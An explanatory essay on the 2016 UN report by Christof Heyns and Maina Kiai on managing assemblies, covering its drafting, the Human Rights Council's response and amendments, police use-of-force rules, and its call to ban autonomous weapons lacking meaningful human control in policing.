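# The 2016 UN report by Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai on managing assemblies and on autonomous weapons in policing

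## Who asked for the report, how was it written, and what authority does it have?

Two independent United Nations experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, wrote *The proper management of assemblies* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016), a report on how governments and police should handle protests and other gatherings. It is dated 4 February 2016 and numbered A/HRC/31/66, and they presented it in Geneva on 9 March. Its 98 paragraphs are arranged around ten principles. Under each principle, the report summarises the international law and then lists practical recommendations, 54 in all. Most of it concerns everyday police work such as notice periods, dispersal orders and complaints. A single recommendation calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control".

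Heyns and Kiai wrote the report for the Human Rights Council in Geneva, a UN body of 47 elected states that debates human rights and adopts non-binding resolutions on them. The Council appoints independent, unpaid experts called special rapporteurs, who each report on one human rights subject, known as their mandate. Kiai, a Kenyan lawyer, held the mandate on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association. Heyns, a South African law professor, held the mandate on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, which in practice means unlawful killings, including those by police.

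The Human Rights Committee is separate from the Human Rights Council, despite the similar name. Its members are experts, not states, and they monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in this field. The Committee publishes its interpretations of the treaty as general comments, which are authoritative but not themselves binding.

### The request

In their *Joint Statement* to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns and Kiai (2016) traced the work back to a panel discussion in September 2011, a 2012 request for a report on best practices and a seminar in December 2013. The Council commissioned their report on 28 March 2014 in resolution 25/38, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests* (2014), which passed by 31 votes to 9, with 7 abstentions. The Council asked the two rapporteurs for practical recommendations drawn from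 "best practices and lessons learned" and told them to consult states, UN agencies, civil society and practitioners. The report was due at the Council's thirty-first session, two years later, and they were to do the work "from within existing resources".

The Council asked two rapporteurs because assemblies raise issues under both their mandates. Much of resolution 25/38 concerns deaths. The Council expressed deep concern about executions and torture of people exercising their right to assemble, affirmed that nothing can justify indiscriminate lethal force against a crowd, and called for an investigation of any death or significant injury during a protest. These matters fall under the executions mandate, while the assembly mandate covers questions such as whether organisers need a permit. In remarks published by HRHN, a network of human rights organisations, Heyns said the Council had never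 before asked two mandates to compile recommendations on assemblies jointly. He took the request as a sign of how many different rights are at stake when people gather.

The pairing was also legally useful because the right of peaceful assembly protects only peaceful assemblies. An expert on that right alone has less law to rely on when participants turn violent, whereas the right to life does not lapse in the same way. Kiai and Heyns therefore hold that violent participants forfeit the right of peaceful assembly but keep all their other rights, subject to the normal limitations, and that "no assembly should thus be considered unprotected".

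### How the authors worked

The rapporteurs met states four times. The first meeting took place in Geneva in June 2015, and there the states asked for regional sessions. Two followed in August, in Pretoria for Africa and the Middle East and in Istanbul for Asia and the Pacific. Delegates from 54 states, rather more than a quarter of the UN's membership, came to the last meeting in Geneva in October. (The authors' statement to the Council gives "over 54 States" for the meetings as a whole, which is compatible with the report's figure but less exact.)

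A parallel set of four regional consultations, in Santiago, Pretoria, Istanbul and Geneva, brought in more than 90 experts from civil society, national human rights institutions, regional bodies and policing. Heyns and Kiai also received 37 replies to a questionnaire. A nine-member advisory panel commented at various stages. Its members included Otto Adang, a Dutch researcher on crowd policing, and Asma Jahangir, a Pakistani lawyer who had held Heyns's mandate before him. Two researchers, Eleanor Jenkin and Kathleen Hardy, helped with the writing.

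The consultation was wide for an unfunded project, but states did not negotiate or approve the text, and attending the Geneva consultation did not commit a government to anything. The footnotes list the meetings and otherwise cite judgments, treaties, earlier UN reports and existing guidelines. None of them cites a particular questionnaire reply or a practice that a police force described in Pretoria or Santiago. Heyns and Kiai say they drew on "global experience and lessons learned", but readers have to take that largely on trust because they cannot trace a given recommendation back to the experience behind it.

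### The terms

Kiai and Heyns define an assembly as an intentional and temporary gathering in a public or private space for a specific purpose. This includes demonstrations, strikes, processions, rallies and sit-ins, and can include concerts and sporting events. Long occupations also count as temporary. The report concentrates on gatherings that challenge mainstream positions or established interests, because the Council requested it in a resolution about protests. But the request refers to "assemblies" without the word "peaceful", so Kiai and Heyns covered violent gatherings as well. They read "management" broadly, to include helping an assembly to happen as well as controlling it.

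Three rules govern police force throughout the report, and they do different jobs:

- **Necessity** limits police to the least harmful means that will work. The authors call this a factual assessment of cause and effect.
- **Proportionality** sets a ceiling according to the threat, and here the authors speak of a value judgement. Suppose that shooting a man really were the only way to stop him breaking a window. The shot might pass the test of necessity and would still fail this one.
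- **Precaution** applies earlier. Police must plan, train and equip themselves so as to avoid force or keep its harm small, and a state may have to answer for bad planning even where the force its officers eventually used was necessary and proportionate.

Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and rubber bullets, are meant to subdue people without killing them, though they can still kill or maim. In 2014 the Council called them "non-lethal weapons". Kiai and Heyns preferred "less-lethal" and warned that such weapons can cause deaths. The Council used their term in its 2016 resolution.

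The report does not define its terms for the newest weapons. In ordinary usage, an autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. With a remotely controlled weapon, a person at a distance still decides when to use force. Meaningful human control usually means enough human judgement over each use of force for a person to be said to decide it. Kiai and Heyns do not say how much judgement is enough.

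### What is law in it and what is advice

The report is not legally binding, because neither special rapporteurs nor the Council that appoints them can make law. A government therefore does not break international law merely by ignoring a recommendation.

Much of the report, however, restates duties that states already have. The chief source is the Covenant, whose article 21 protects peaceful assembly and lists the grounds on which a state may restrict it. States that have ratified the Covenant owe those duties whatever they think of Kiai and Heyns. (Not every state has: in 2016 China and Cuba, both critics of the Council's work on protests, had signed the treaty without ratifying it.)

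The report's layout and wording help readers tell obligations from advice. Each of the ten parts opens with paragraphs on the applicable standards and closes with a lettered list headed "Practical recommendations". "Must" usually marks an obligation and "should" a piece of advice. On notice periods, for example, Heyns and Kiai write in the legal summary that the period should not be unreasonably long but must leave the authorities time to prepare. They then recommend a maximum of several days, ideally 48 hours. That limit is their view of what is reasonable and does not appear in any treaty.

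Neither guide is fully reliable. Some recommendations also use "must", such as the one on setting up systems for reporting the use of force, and the legal summaries often use "should". Readers therefore also need to check the footnotes, which cite sources of very different authority. Some cite the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the European state in the case but are only persuasive for a government in Asia. Others cite the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which is a widely accepted UN standard but not a treaty. Even the claim that states "are required" to procure less-lethal weapons has a footnote to guidelines by Amnesty International, which is a campaigning organisation, and no government has ratified them.

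On this reading, the call to prohibit autonomous weapons is advice. It appears in a list of recommendations and uses the word "should", so it proposes a rule rather than describing an existing one.

### The Council's answer

Two weeks after the presentation, the UN Human Rights Council responded with resolution 31/37, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests*. It passed on 24 March 2016 by 31 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions. Burundi, China, Cuba, Russia and Venezuela voted against, and the Congo did not vote.

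The Council "takes note with appreciation" of the recommendations. It encourages all states to give them "due consideration" and describes them as "a useful tool" for meeting their obligations, including in domestic law and practice. This falls well short of endorsement. In UN drafting, "takes note" alone signals neither approval nor disapproval, and "with appreciation" adds a positive tone. The Council did not adopt the recommendations as its own or ask states to report on carrying them out, but it did invite them to raise the management of assemblies in the universal periodic review, in which states examine one another's human rights records. On weapons, the resolution covers only training in less-lethal ones and does not mention autonomous or remotely controlled weapons.

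Opponents tabled eight amendments, numbered L.72 to L.79. ARTICLE 19's *UNHRC 31* (2016) is a joint letter in which the free-expression group and other organisations urged states to reject all eight. The introduction to the letter describes the amendments as Russian-led, while the official record, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council on its thirty-first session* (2019), says that China introduced them on the floor. Both countries sponsored all eight. The sponsors withdrew two before the vote, and the Council rejected the other six.

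Four of the amendments went directly at the report:

- Amendment L.76 would have cut the words "with appreciation", leaving the bare "takes note", along with the list of rights that the rapporteurs had analysed. It lost by 24 votes to 13, with 9 abstentions, the widest opposition that any of the six met.
- Amendment L.77, one of the two withdrawn, would have turned "a useful tool" into recommendations that "might be useful", with no mention of domestic laws and procedures.
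- Amendment L.78 would have removed the encouragement to discuss follow-up to the report with organisers, civil society and others. It fell by 23 to 13, with 10 abstentions.
- Amendment L.79 would have dropped Heyns's mandate by name from the call for further work and confined that work to "peaceful assemblies". The Council rejected it by 22 to 13, with 11 abstentions.

L.79 would have undone the 2014 pairing of the two rapporteurs by naming only the assembly rapporteur. It would also have removed violent gatherings, where police are most likely to kill, from the request.

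Amendment L.72 was less direct. It would have replaced the list of earlier resolutions, including the one that commissioned the report, with a general reference to past decisions. The other three amendments concerned protest more broadly, covering the place of national law (L.73, also withdrawn), the term "peaceful protests" (L.74) and the duties of organisers (L.75). L.75 came closest to passing, with 17 votes for and 23 against, which suggests that more states were uneasy about protest organisers than about the report.

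The drafting reflected a disagreement about the report's authority. According to the debate summary in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions and Closes Its Thirty-First Regular Session* (2016), China wanted states to treat the report "as a reference" and not as a means of interfering in other countries' judicial sovereignty. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, strongly encouraged states to use it as a tool. Nobody in the debate claimed that the recommendations were binding, so the two positions are legally closer than they sound. China's position is harder to defend where the report restates treaty duties, at least for states that have accepted the treaty.

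Thirty-one states voted in favour in both 2014 and 2016, although ARTICLE 19 reported "increased support compared to two years ago". Opposition fell from nine states to five, partly because the Council's membership had changed and Pakistan, which voted against in 2014, no longer had a vote. South Africa and Viet Nam went from voting against to abstaining, and Kenya and India from voting against to voting in favour. India stated reservations, and had first backed all six amendments that came to a vote.

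## What does it tell governments and police to do when people assemble?

Kiai and Heyns sort their rules under ten principles:

1. States must respect and ensure the rights of everyone taking part.
2. Everyone has an inalienable right to take part in peaceful assemblies.
3. Restrictions on peaceful assemblies must meet international human rights standards.
4. States must facilitate peaceful assembly.
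5. Police may use force only when it is strictly unavoidable.
6. Everyone may observe, monitor and record assemblies.
7. Collecting personal information must not interfere impermissibly with privacy or other rights.
8. Everyone has a right to information about assemblies.
9. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights at assemblies.
10. States must answer for what their officials do.

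The principles differ a good deal in weight. Force takes up 18 paragraphs and access to information four.

### Notice instead of permission

Officials should presume that an assembly is lawful and peaceful. They should read "peaceful" broadly, looking at how people conduct the assembly and what they intend. Organisers need not show that a march will be peaceful. An authority that wants to stop it has to justify doing so, and a mere risk of violence is not enough for a ban. Human Rights House Foundation (2016), a campaigning organisation, told the Council that governments were increasingly banning demonstrations for lack of proof that they would be peaceful.

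Kiai and Heyns reject permit systems, because a right that needs official permission is really a privilege. They accept notification systems, in which organisers state the date, time and place, with contact details where relevant, and can go ahead without waiting for a reply. The notice period should be a few days at most, "ideally within 48 hours", and giving notice should be free. Spontaneous assemblies are exempt, as are those too small to need any preparation by the authorities.

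Failing to notify the authorities does not make an assembly unlawful, and organisers should not be fined or imprisoned for it. Since there is little penalty for failing to notify, organisers' main reason to give notice is that police who know about a march can help it go smoothly.

The state owes the same help to counter-protesters, who should, as far as possible, be within sight and sound of the people they oppose. They lose this protection if they organise to stop the others from assembling.

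### Restrictions and help

A state may restrict an assembly only on the grounds in the Covenant, such as public safety or the rights of others. The restriction must be based on a law clear enough for people to foresee its effect. It must also suit its protective purpose and be the least intrusive measure that would work. Blanket bans never meet this test because they prevent officials from considering each assembly individually. A government that invokes national security must prove the precise threat, and a general reference to "the security situation" is not enough. Officials may restrict an assembly's message only in narrow cases, such as incitement to violence against an ethnic group.

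Kiai and Heyns consider assemblies as legitimate a use of public space as commerce or traffic, so drivers and shopkeepers must tolerate some disruption and even some lost trade.

Kiai and Heyns recommend that authorities put a proposed restriction in writing, give reasons and hear the organisers, early enough for an appeal to finish before the assembly starts. That would be hard with the ideal of 48 hours' notice, because a city would have two days to study the plan, propose a change and hear objections, and a court would need part of that time to rule. Kiai and Heyns mention urgent interim relief but give no timetable.

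The state, not the organiser, should pay for facilitating an assembly, including traffic management, medical help and cleaning up. Police should appoint a contact person whose job is separate from other policing, though organisers are free not to talk to them. Taking part in a peaceful assembly is not a reason to search someone. Mass arrests are often arbitrary, and officers should not stop, search or arrest people on their way to a peaceful assembly unless there is a clear and present danger of imminent violence.

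### Five tests for force

Kiai and Heyns test force for legality and accountability, as well as for necessity, proportionality and precaution. Under their approach, any use of force must pass all five tests.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does an adequate domestic law authorise the force? | The law lets officers "do all things necessary" and sets no other limit |
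| Precaution | Did the state plan, train and equip its officers to avoid force? | Officers carry guns and batons, with nothing in between |
| Necessity | Would anything milder have worked? | Officers beat a man who would have left after a warning |
| Proportionality | Does the threat justify this much harm? | An officer shoots a fleeing thief who endangers nobody |
| Accountability | Does an independent body investigate and can it lead to sanctions? | Nobody examines a suspicious death |

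The reasoning behind the table comes largely from Heyns (2014), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He pictured necessity as a ladder that police climb only as far as they must, and proportionality as the limit on how high they may go. Necessity also concerns timing, so lethal force requires an immediate threat, which Heyns described as "a matter of seconds, not hours".

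A failure of precaution can violate the right to life even when the use of force itself does not. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had killed suspects whom they wrongly but honestly believed to be about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers' use of force did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. A failure of accountability can also be a violation in itself. Courts have found violations of the right to life because a state failed to investigate a killing, even where the evidence did not firmly tie the killing to its agents.

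The distinctions have practical consequences because national laws often leave one of the tests out. Heyns reviewed legislation from 146 countries and found that many provisions stated necessity or proportionality too weakly, or omitted one or both. A law that asks only for as little force as necessary would let police shoot the fleeing thief if nothing milder could stop him. (He looked at statutes, not court rulings or police orders, so some of these countries may have limits elsewhere in their law.)

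### Weapons, dispersal and soldiers

Police may fire only at an imminent threat, to protect life or prevent life-threatening injuries, and only when nothing less would work. This is slightly stricter than the UN's Basic Principles on force and firearms, which set the threshold at "death or serious injury". Intentional killing is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to save another life. Police should never use firearms simply to disperse a crowd, and Kiai and Heyns rule out any use of automatic firearms at assemblies.

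They want officers to have less-lethal weapons so that the choice is not between a baton and a gun. But independent experts should test the weapons first, and a force should buy them only if it can train people to use them. Tear gas and water cannon need detailed, published rules because they tend by design to be indiscriminate. Shields and helmets are for defence only. (Remotely controlled and autonomous weapons have rules of their own.)

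Dispersal is a last resort, partly because it can itself lead to violence. Police should disperse a violent assembly only if the violence is serious and widespread and poses an imminent threat to people or property, and only after they have taken all reasonable measures to facilitate the assembly and protect those in it. A threat to property may help to justify dispersal, but it never justifies shooting anyone.

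Police may disperse a peaceful assembly only in rare cases, such as when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence and milder measures have failed to stop the incitement. They may also disperse an assembly that blocks a hospital's emergency entrance or closes a major highway for days.

As a general rule, soldiers should not police assemblies. If exceptional circumstances require them, they must answer to civilian authorities and follow the same human rights rules as the police. The state must also train and equip them well in advance.

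### An example: 5,000 marchers and 20 stone-throwers

Suppose 5,000 people march through a city without telling the authorities. They block a main road, and 20 of them throw stones at the police.

The lack of notice gives police no power to end the march. If the march was spontaneous, no notice was required. If somebody planned it, a notification law could reasonably have covered a march of this size, and the organiser may have broken that law. Kiai and Heyns rule out dispersing it for that reason even then. Notice exists to help the authorities prepare, and police can still do much of that work late by diverting traffic, looking for someone to talk to and bringing in medical help.

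A blocked road does not by itself justify dispersing a march. A city has to tolerate temporary disruption, though police could ask the marchers to leave a lane open for ambulances. Dispersal becomes arguable when the interference is "serious and sustained", as when a highway is closed for days. Blocking a road for an afternoon falls well short of that, but Kiai and Heyns set no threshold between the two, and a commander facing a twelve-hour blockade would have to use judgement.

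When 20 of the 5,000 marchers start throwing stones, they forfeit their own right of peaceful assembly, but the other 4,980 keep theirs because each person holds the right individually. Police may arrest the throwers, and shields and helmets may let officers hold their position without hitting back. If officers need force, they may use the minimum necessary against the people who are violent. Tear gas would be hard to defend, since it would reach hundreds of peaceful marchers to stop a few violent ones. Officers could lawfully use a firearm only if a particular attacker were about to kill or gravely injure someone and nothing else could prevent it.

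If 20 people throw stones during a march of 5,000, they are 0.4 per cent of the crowd, so the violence is not widespread. Police should isolate the stone-throwers and let the march continue, even if nobody gave notice of it, because lack of notice is not a ground for dispersal.

If hundreds joined in and police tried and failed to isolate them, a senior officer with accurate information from the ground could then order dispersal. Police would have to announce the order audibly and give people reasonable time to leave before intervening, and the limits on force would still apply. Afterwards, the authorities would have to keep any footage showing force or arrests and review any force that might have been unlawful.

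### Recording, data, companies and accountability

The report says that anyone may film an assembly, including the police operation, and may "record back" when an officer is filming them. It says police need a judge's warrant to seize the recording, and that monitors and journalists keep their protection even if the assembly turns violent.

Kiai and Heyns are more cautious about filming by the state because it can frighten people away. They want signs or other warnings that cameras or drones are recording, limits on how long police keep personal data, and a judge's authorisation for undercover work. They say states should have "robust and appropriate protections" for privacy and safety before adopting facial recognition, but they don't call for a ban, and the wording leaves open what would count as robust. They think body-worn cameras, with privacy safeguards, could be a useful check on police.

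States should publish their rules for policing assemblies, including the types of equipment officers routinely use. Privately owned squares and shopping malls that serve as public space should count as public space for protest. States should also protect organisers from frivolous lawsuits. Private security guards should not do police work at assemblies.

Superiors are responsible for their officers' unlawful use of force if they knew or should have known of it and did not do everything in their power to stop or report it. An independent body should investigate every use of force, and an officer under investigation should not return to field duty until cleared.

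Six months after presenting the recommendations, Kiai turned them into a scorecard, *10 Principles for the proper management of assemblies* (Kiai, 2016). Users give their country one point for each of 100 indicators it meets. The scorecard is easy to use but crude, because ratifying the Covenant earns the same single point as not requiring organisers to supply stewards. Some rules also appear only in the legal summaries and not in the indicators. None of the ten indicators under the second principle covers whether a state punishes organisers for what other people do, so a country could do that and still get full marks on the right to take part.

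### What states objected to

Organisers' liability was one of the main complaints when the UN Human Rights Council debated the recommendations on 9 March 2016. According to UN Geneva's summary, Russia regretted that there were no recommendations to organisers, and India saw no reason to exempt organisers from responsibility for disorder that participants caused. Later that month, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia proposed an amendment, L.75, that would have urged states to make organisers aware of their "duties and responsibilities" for participants' conduct.

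Kiai and Heyns had given three reasons against holding organisers liable for what others do at an assembly. It violates the principle that people are liable only for their own acts, it weakens trust between organisers and police, and it deters people from organising. In his reply, Heyns said that criminal responsibility is personal and that rights come before responsibilities. Kiai added that liability would produce leaderless protests, with nobody for the police to talk to. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Member States of the UN Human Rights Council* (2016) also warned that opponents of a protest can plant people in it to provoke violence, for which the organiser would then be liable.

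These are good arguments against punishing an organiser because a stranger threw a stone, but they apply less to an organiser's own carelessness. Kiai and Heyns write that organisers "should make reasonable efforts" to obey the law and encourage peaceful conduct, but they don't write what should happen to an organiser who expects violence and makes no effort. Russia was also nearly right about the text, since the sentence about reasonable efforts is in a legal summary and the closest thing to a recommendation for organisers is that stewards should be trained and easy to identify.

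Morocco wanted the recommendations to exclude assemblies that were not peaceful. This is the weakest of the objections. Violent participants keep their other rights, so the exclusion would have removed the guidance where it was most needed. The Basic Principles also already covered violent assemblies.

Kiai's reply was less convincing. He told the Council that there could be "violent protesters but not violent protests". That fits the 20 stone-throwers, but it is hard to reconcile with a text that expressly covers "non-peaceful assemblies". Iran had asked the harder question of how police should tell people apart in a large assembly where most have broken the law. The advice to isolate violent individuals is little help in that situation. UN Geneva records no direct reply to Iran's question.

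Russia's remaining objection was that Kiai and Heyns read the Covenant too broadly and ignored each state's circumstances. Heyns answered that rights are inherent and come without conditions. That supports having universal rules but does not show that the Covenant contains these particular ones. Russia also co-sponsored Amendment L.73 to the UN Human Rights Council resolution. The amendment would have named national legislation as the legal framework for assemblies, but only where it was consistent with a state's international obligations. Its sponsors therefore accepted that those obligations limit national law, and the remaining dispute is over what the obligations are.

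Russia had a fair point about method, because several of the rules rest on European judgments, which are persuasive but not binding elsewhere. But Russia was poorly placed to make it, because it was then a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty behind those judgments. The footnotes on tolerating disruption, on bans based on a mere risk and on communicating with organisers all cite cases that Russia had lost.

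## What does it say about autonomous and remotely controlled weapons, and why?

Kiai and Heyns deal with these weapons in three short passages, all in the part on the use of force:

- In paragraph 56, part of the legal summary, Kiai and Heyns note that more and more remotely controlled weapons are coming onto the market, particularly for policing assemblies. "Great caution should be exercised in this regard," they write. Where police use advanced technology, officers "must, at all times, remain personally in control". What they must control is "the actual delivery or release of force".
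- Paragraph 67(f) is a recommendation in two halves. The first reads: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". The second reads: "remotely controlled force should only ever be used with the greatest caution".
- In paragraph 67(i) they write that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights "should convene an expert group". It would examine how human rights law applies to "less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems for law enforcement purposes", with assemblies as one focus.

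Paragraph 56 is stricter than the recommendation in paragraph 67(f), so a police force that read only the recommendations would miss the stricter rule. For example, a machine might pick its own target and fire unless a supervisor cancels within ten seconds. If the supervisor has a real chance to cancel, the machine is arguably under meaningful human control, so the ban in 67(f) might not cover it. It would still violate paragraph 56, because no officer released the force.

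The word "require" is also awkward. Taken literally, the ban covers a weapon that can run by itself, even if police always operate it with an officer at the controls. Heyns's other writings suggest that he meant weapons without human control, and the ban makes more sense that way.

### How far the ban reaches

The ban in 67(f) is not explicitly limited to assemblies. Kiai and Heyns included that limit one line earlier, in 67(e), which rules out automatic firearms "in the policing of assemblies", so they probably left it out of 67(f) deliberately. Read literally, 67(f) covers prisons, borders and battlefields. Applying it to battlefields is a stretch, because the Council had asked for recommendations on assemblies and the surrounding text is about police work. The most natural reading is that the ban covers all policing, which also fits the wording of 67(i).

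Kiai and Heyns don't say who should prohibit the weapons or which activities the prohibition should cover. It could be a treaty, a national law or a rule on police purchasing, and it could ban only the weapons' use or also their research and sale.

The phrase "whether with lethal or less lethal force" comes from paragraph 86 of Heyns's *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), a report to the UN General Assembly (A/69/265). It does not appear in the joint report, though some accounts credit Heyns and Kiai with opposing autonomous weapons in those words. Writing eighteen months before the joint report, Heyns left open whether such weapons could be lawful at all in policing, saying that "serious consideration needs to be given" to the question.

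Even so, the ban probably does cover less-lethal weapons. In a footnote to the same 2014 report, Heyns said he had stopped using the word "lethal" for these systems because it left out policing uses, and 67(f) doesn't use the word. Amnesty International also preferred to leave it out, since the weapons can have lethal or less-lethal effects. The distinction is also hard to draw. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that even a household hammer can be lethal or not depending on how someone uses it, so designers can rarely guarantee that a weapon won't kill. Tear gas, for example, can kill in a confined space or by starting a stampede.

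The references in paragraph 56 give weak support for its "must", though the word makes the rule look like settled law. One is to Heyns's own 2014 report, which left the main question open. The other is to general comment No. 3, adopted in November 2015 by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the body that interprets the African Charter. Kebebew reprints much of the comment in *Africa, The AfCHPR on the interplay between human rights and IHL*. Paragraph 56 follows paragraph 31 of the comment almost word for word. The Commission also said that officers' control must be capable of ensuring respect for the rights of each individual and of the general public. Kiai and Heyns left that out and added "at all times".

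The general comment interprets a treaty among African states, so it can't by itself create a duty for the rest of the world. It also isn't wholly independent support, because Heyns's own centre, the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria, assisted the working group that first drafted it, according to an editor's note to Just Security's *The New African Commission General Comment on the Right to Life* (2015).

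The Commission had required personal control from police and, in a separate paragraph on armed conflict, wrote that machine autonomy "should be subject to meaningful human control". Kiai and Heyns used both phrases for policing, which may explain why the chapter contains two different tests.

### From a pause to a ban

Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, first raised the subject at the UN in 2010, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the two men's work. Three years later Heyns devoted a report to it (A/HRC/23/47). He asked every state for a moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of what he then called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratorium would last until states had agreed on an international framework.

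That report was mostly about war, and he described it as "a call for pause". He accepted that the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances. But he warned that governments could turn them on demonstrators, and that it would be even harder for the weapons to meet the stricter rules that apply outside war. Common Dreams (2013) reported that when he presented the report in May 2013, he told the Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". In an undated interview with Army Technology, he said it was "too early to say it should be an illegal weapon".

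In 2014 Heyns turned to policing and asked whether autonomous weapons could be lawful there. The joint report of February 2016 called for a ban. Heyns (2016) was just as firm in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, an article developed from a talk he gave in May 2014. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "should have no role to play in law enforcement".

Kiai and Heyns do not explain the change. Heyns comes closest to explaining it in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), where he wrote that the global debate had advanced far enough to make it easier to take a firm view. By then he wanted a ban in war as well. The shift is smaller than it sounds, because the moratorium would have stopped the whole class of weapons for a time, while the ban would permanently stop only those without meaningful human control.

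Heyns had already asked for a high-level panel in 2013 and for an expert group on policing and private security in 2014. The 2016 report's request for an expert group dropped private security and added assemblies. In September 2016, he told the General Assembly that the Human Rights Council had to stay involved because other UN bodies dealt with weapons in war but did not play the same role in domestic policing. Without the Council, he said, there would be "a clear protection gap".

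### Why Heyns thought policing was different

The joint report does not include the reasoning, which is in the 2014 report and the 2016 article. Heyns began the 2014 discussion with examples of products. Desert Wolf, a South African company, was producing a riot-control drone called the Skunk. Chaotic Moon Studios, an American firm, was developing a drone that could fire an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder. Vanguard Defense Industries' Shadowhawk could carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or a taser with a range of 100 feet. He also listed robotic platforms that could fire tear gas or rubber bullets into a crowd, or mark people with paint. He took most of this from news and company websites, so it is better evidence of what firms were offering than of what police were using.

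His argument starts from the duty of police to protect the public, and a demonstrator throwing a stone is still part of the public. In war, by contrast, a soldier may attack enemy fighters because of their status. Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, later examined autonomous weapons in policing in light of states' duties to actively protect people.

An officer must judge each person separately, because necessity and proportionality depend on what that person is doing and intends. Heyns wrote that police have a "much stronger duty to consider the specific circumstances of each individual case" than soldiers do. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a legal briefing on autonomous weapons, also treats individual assessment as a duty under human rights law.

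Police also need options other than force, such as arrest, which unmanned systems generally cannot carry out. In the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, Heyns said that even a drone under human control could hardly "use the minimum force required by the circumstances" or "assist those who need help".

The argument so far also applies to remotely controlled weapons, which is why the report calls for caution in using them. Autonomy adds three problems. First, Heyns doubted that machines could understand human intentions well enough to choose the right level of force. A man running at a police line, for example, may be attacking it, fleeing from something or looking for his child. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, which Heyns cited, similarly argues that deciding whether a killing is necessary, a last resort and proportionate takes qualitative judgement each time.

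Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. When police are less personally involved in using force, Heyns told the General Assembly, it is unclear "who is responsible if things go wrong", as Common Dreams (2014) reported. In 2013 he had considered who might be held responsible, from programmers and manufacturers to commanders and politicians. The rule that commanders answer for crimes they knew or should have known about is difficult to apply if they can't understand the weapon's software. Heyns suggested remedies such as naming the responsible person in advance and recording every use of force for later review. A police department could adopt both, so the gap in responsibility is not inevitable.

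Heyns's last argument was about dignity. He wrote that using unmanned systems against striking mine workers "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment", even if the weapons were less lethal. This is partly a claim about how people would see such treatment, and he applied it to all unmanned systems.

Heyns did not oppose automation as such. In the 2016 article, he argued that machine autonomy can increase human autonomy where people keep meaningful control. The law should then hold the people in charge to a higher standard, because they have more control over the result.

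### An automatic tear gas system

In the 2014 report, Heyns says that a German company, VDI Technologiezentrum, had developed automatic systems that release tear gas without an operator when someone ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. He gives no source or technical details.

Suppose such a system guards the forecourt of a ministry during a demonstration, and a woman crosses the line because the crowd behind is crushing her.

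| | Officer at the line | Remote operator | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use gas? | The officer | The operator | Nobody at the time |
| Can anyone find out why she crossed? | Yes, by looking and asking | Partly, through a camera | No |
| What else is possible? | Talk to her, help her or arrest her | Warn her again or send officers | Nothing after the warning |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The officer and superiors | The operator and superiors | Whoever installed it, set it or switched it on |
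| Paragraph 56 | Met | Met if the operator decides each release | Not met |
| Paragraph 67(f) | Does not apply | "Greatest caution" | Probably prohibited |

The woman needs help, and gas would make the crush worse. An officer at the line can see that and let her through. A remote operator may see it too but can't pull her out. The automatic system will gas her even if it works perfectly, because its designers treated crossing the line as a threat. A more accurate sensor would not help unless it could also detect why she crossed.

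Heyns's other arguments are weaker here. The system doesn't misjudge her intentions, because it doesn't assess them. Responsibility is also fairly clear, since whoever switched the system on knew what it would do. It is less clear with systems that learn and may behave in ways their owners didn't expect.

It is less certain that 67(f) covers the system. In 2013 Heyns distinguished automatic machines, which work in structured and predictable surroundings, from autonomous ones, which can function in open and changing surroundings, and a tripwire is automatic by that definition. The owner could also point out that people chose the place, the trigger and the dose. In 2017 Heyns accepted that sending a weapon only where there are no civilians is a form of human control, but a forecourt beside a demonstration is not such a place. It would also make little sense for a ban to cover the more sophisticated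 machines and spare the crudest.

The case is plausible. RULAC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a sentry weapon guarding a boundary as background to the Geneva Academy briefing. The briefing also has a section on "non-lethal" autonomous interception.

### Could machines do better?

Heyns himself set out much of the case for such weapons. He noted in 2013 that a robot has no survival instinct, so it can move closer to a suspect and "shoot second". In 2017 he added that machines do not act out of anger or revenge. These advantages could also apply in policing, where a frightened officer may shoot too soon. Human Rights Watch has acknowledged that human officers violate rights too. Unmanned systems can also keep officers out of danger, which was one of the purposes of the Skunk drone.

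Much of this supports remote control rather than autonomy. An operator at a screen is as safe as one who leaves the decision to a computer, and can also wait without personal risk. Autonomy helps only if the machine makes better decisions than the operator, acts faster when speed matters, or does the work of operators the police don't have.

Suppose an autonomous weapon does judge better than an officer. Heyns already doubted in 2013 that machines could read intentions, but progress in AI can overtake that part of his case most easily. In 2017 he considered the possibility that machines would judge better in war, and admitted that a ban might lead to more deaths. He replied that human rights law also forbids torture, even where torture might save lives. The comparison is weak because torture deliberately wrongs its victim, whereas the police may already be entitled to use force and the question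 is who or what decides. There is also a loss when an officer mistakenly kills a bystander whom a better machine would have protected.

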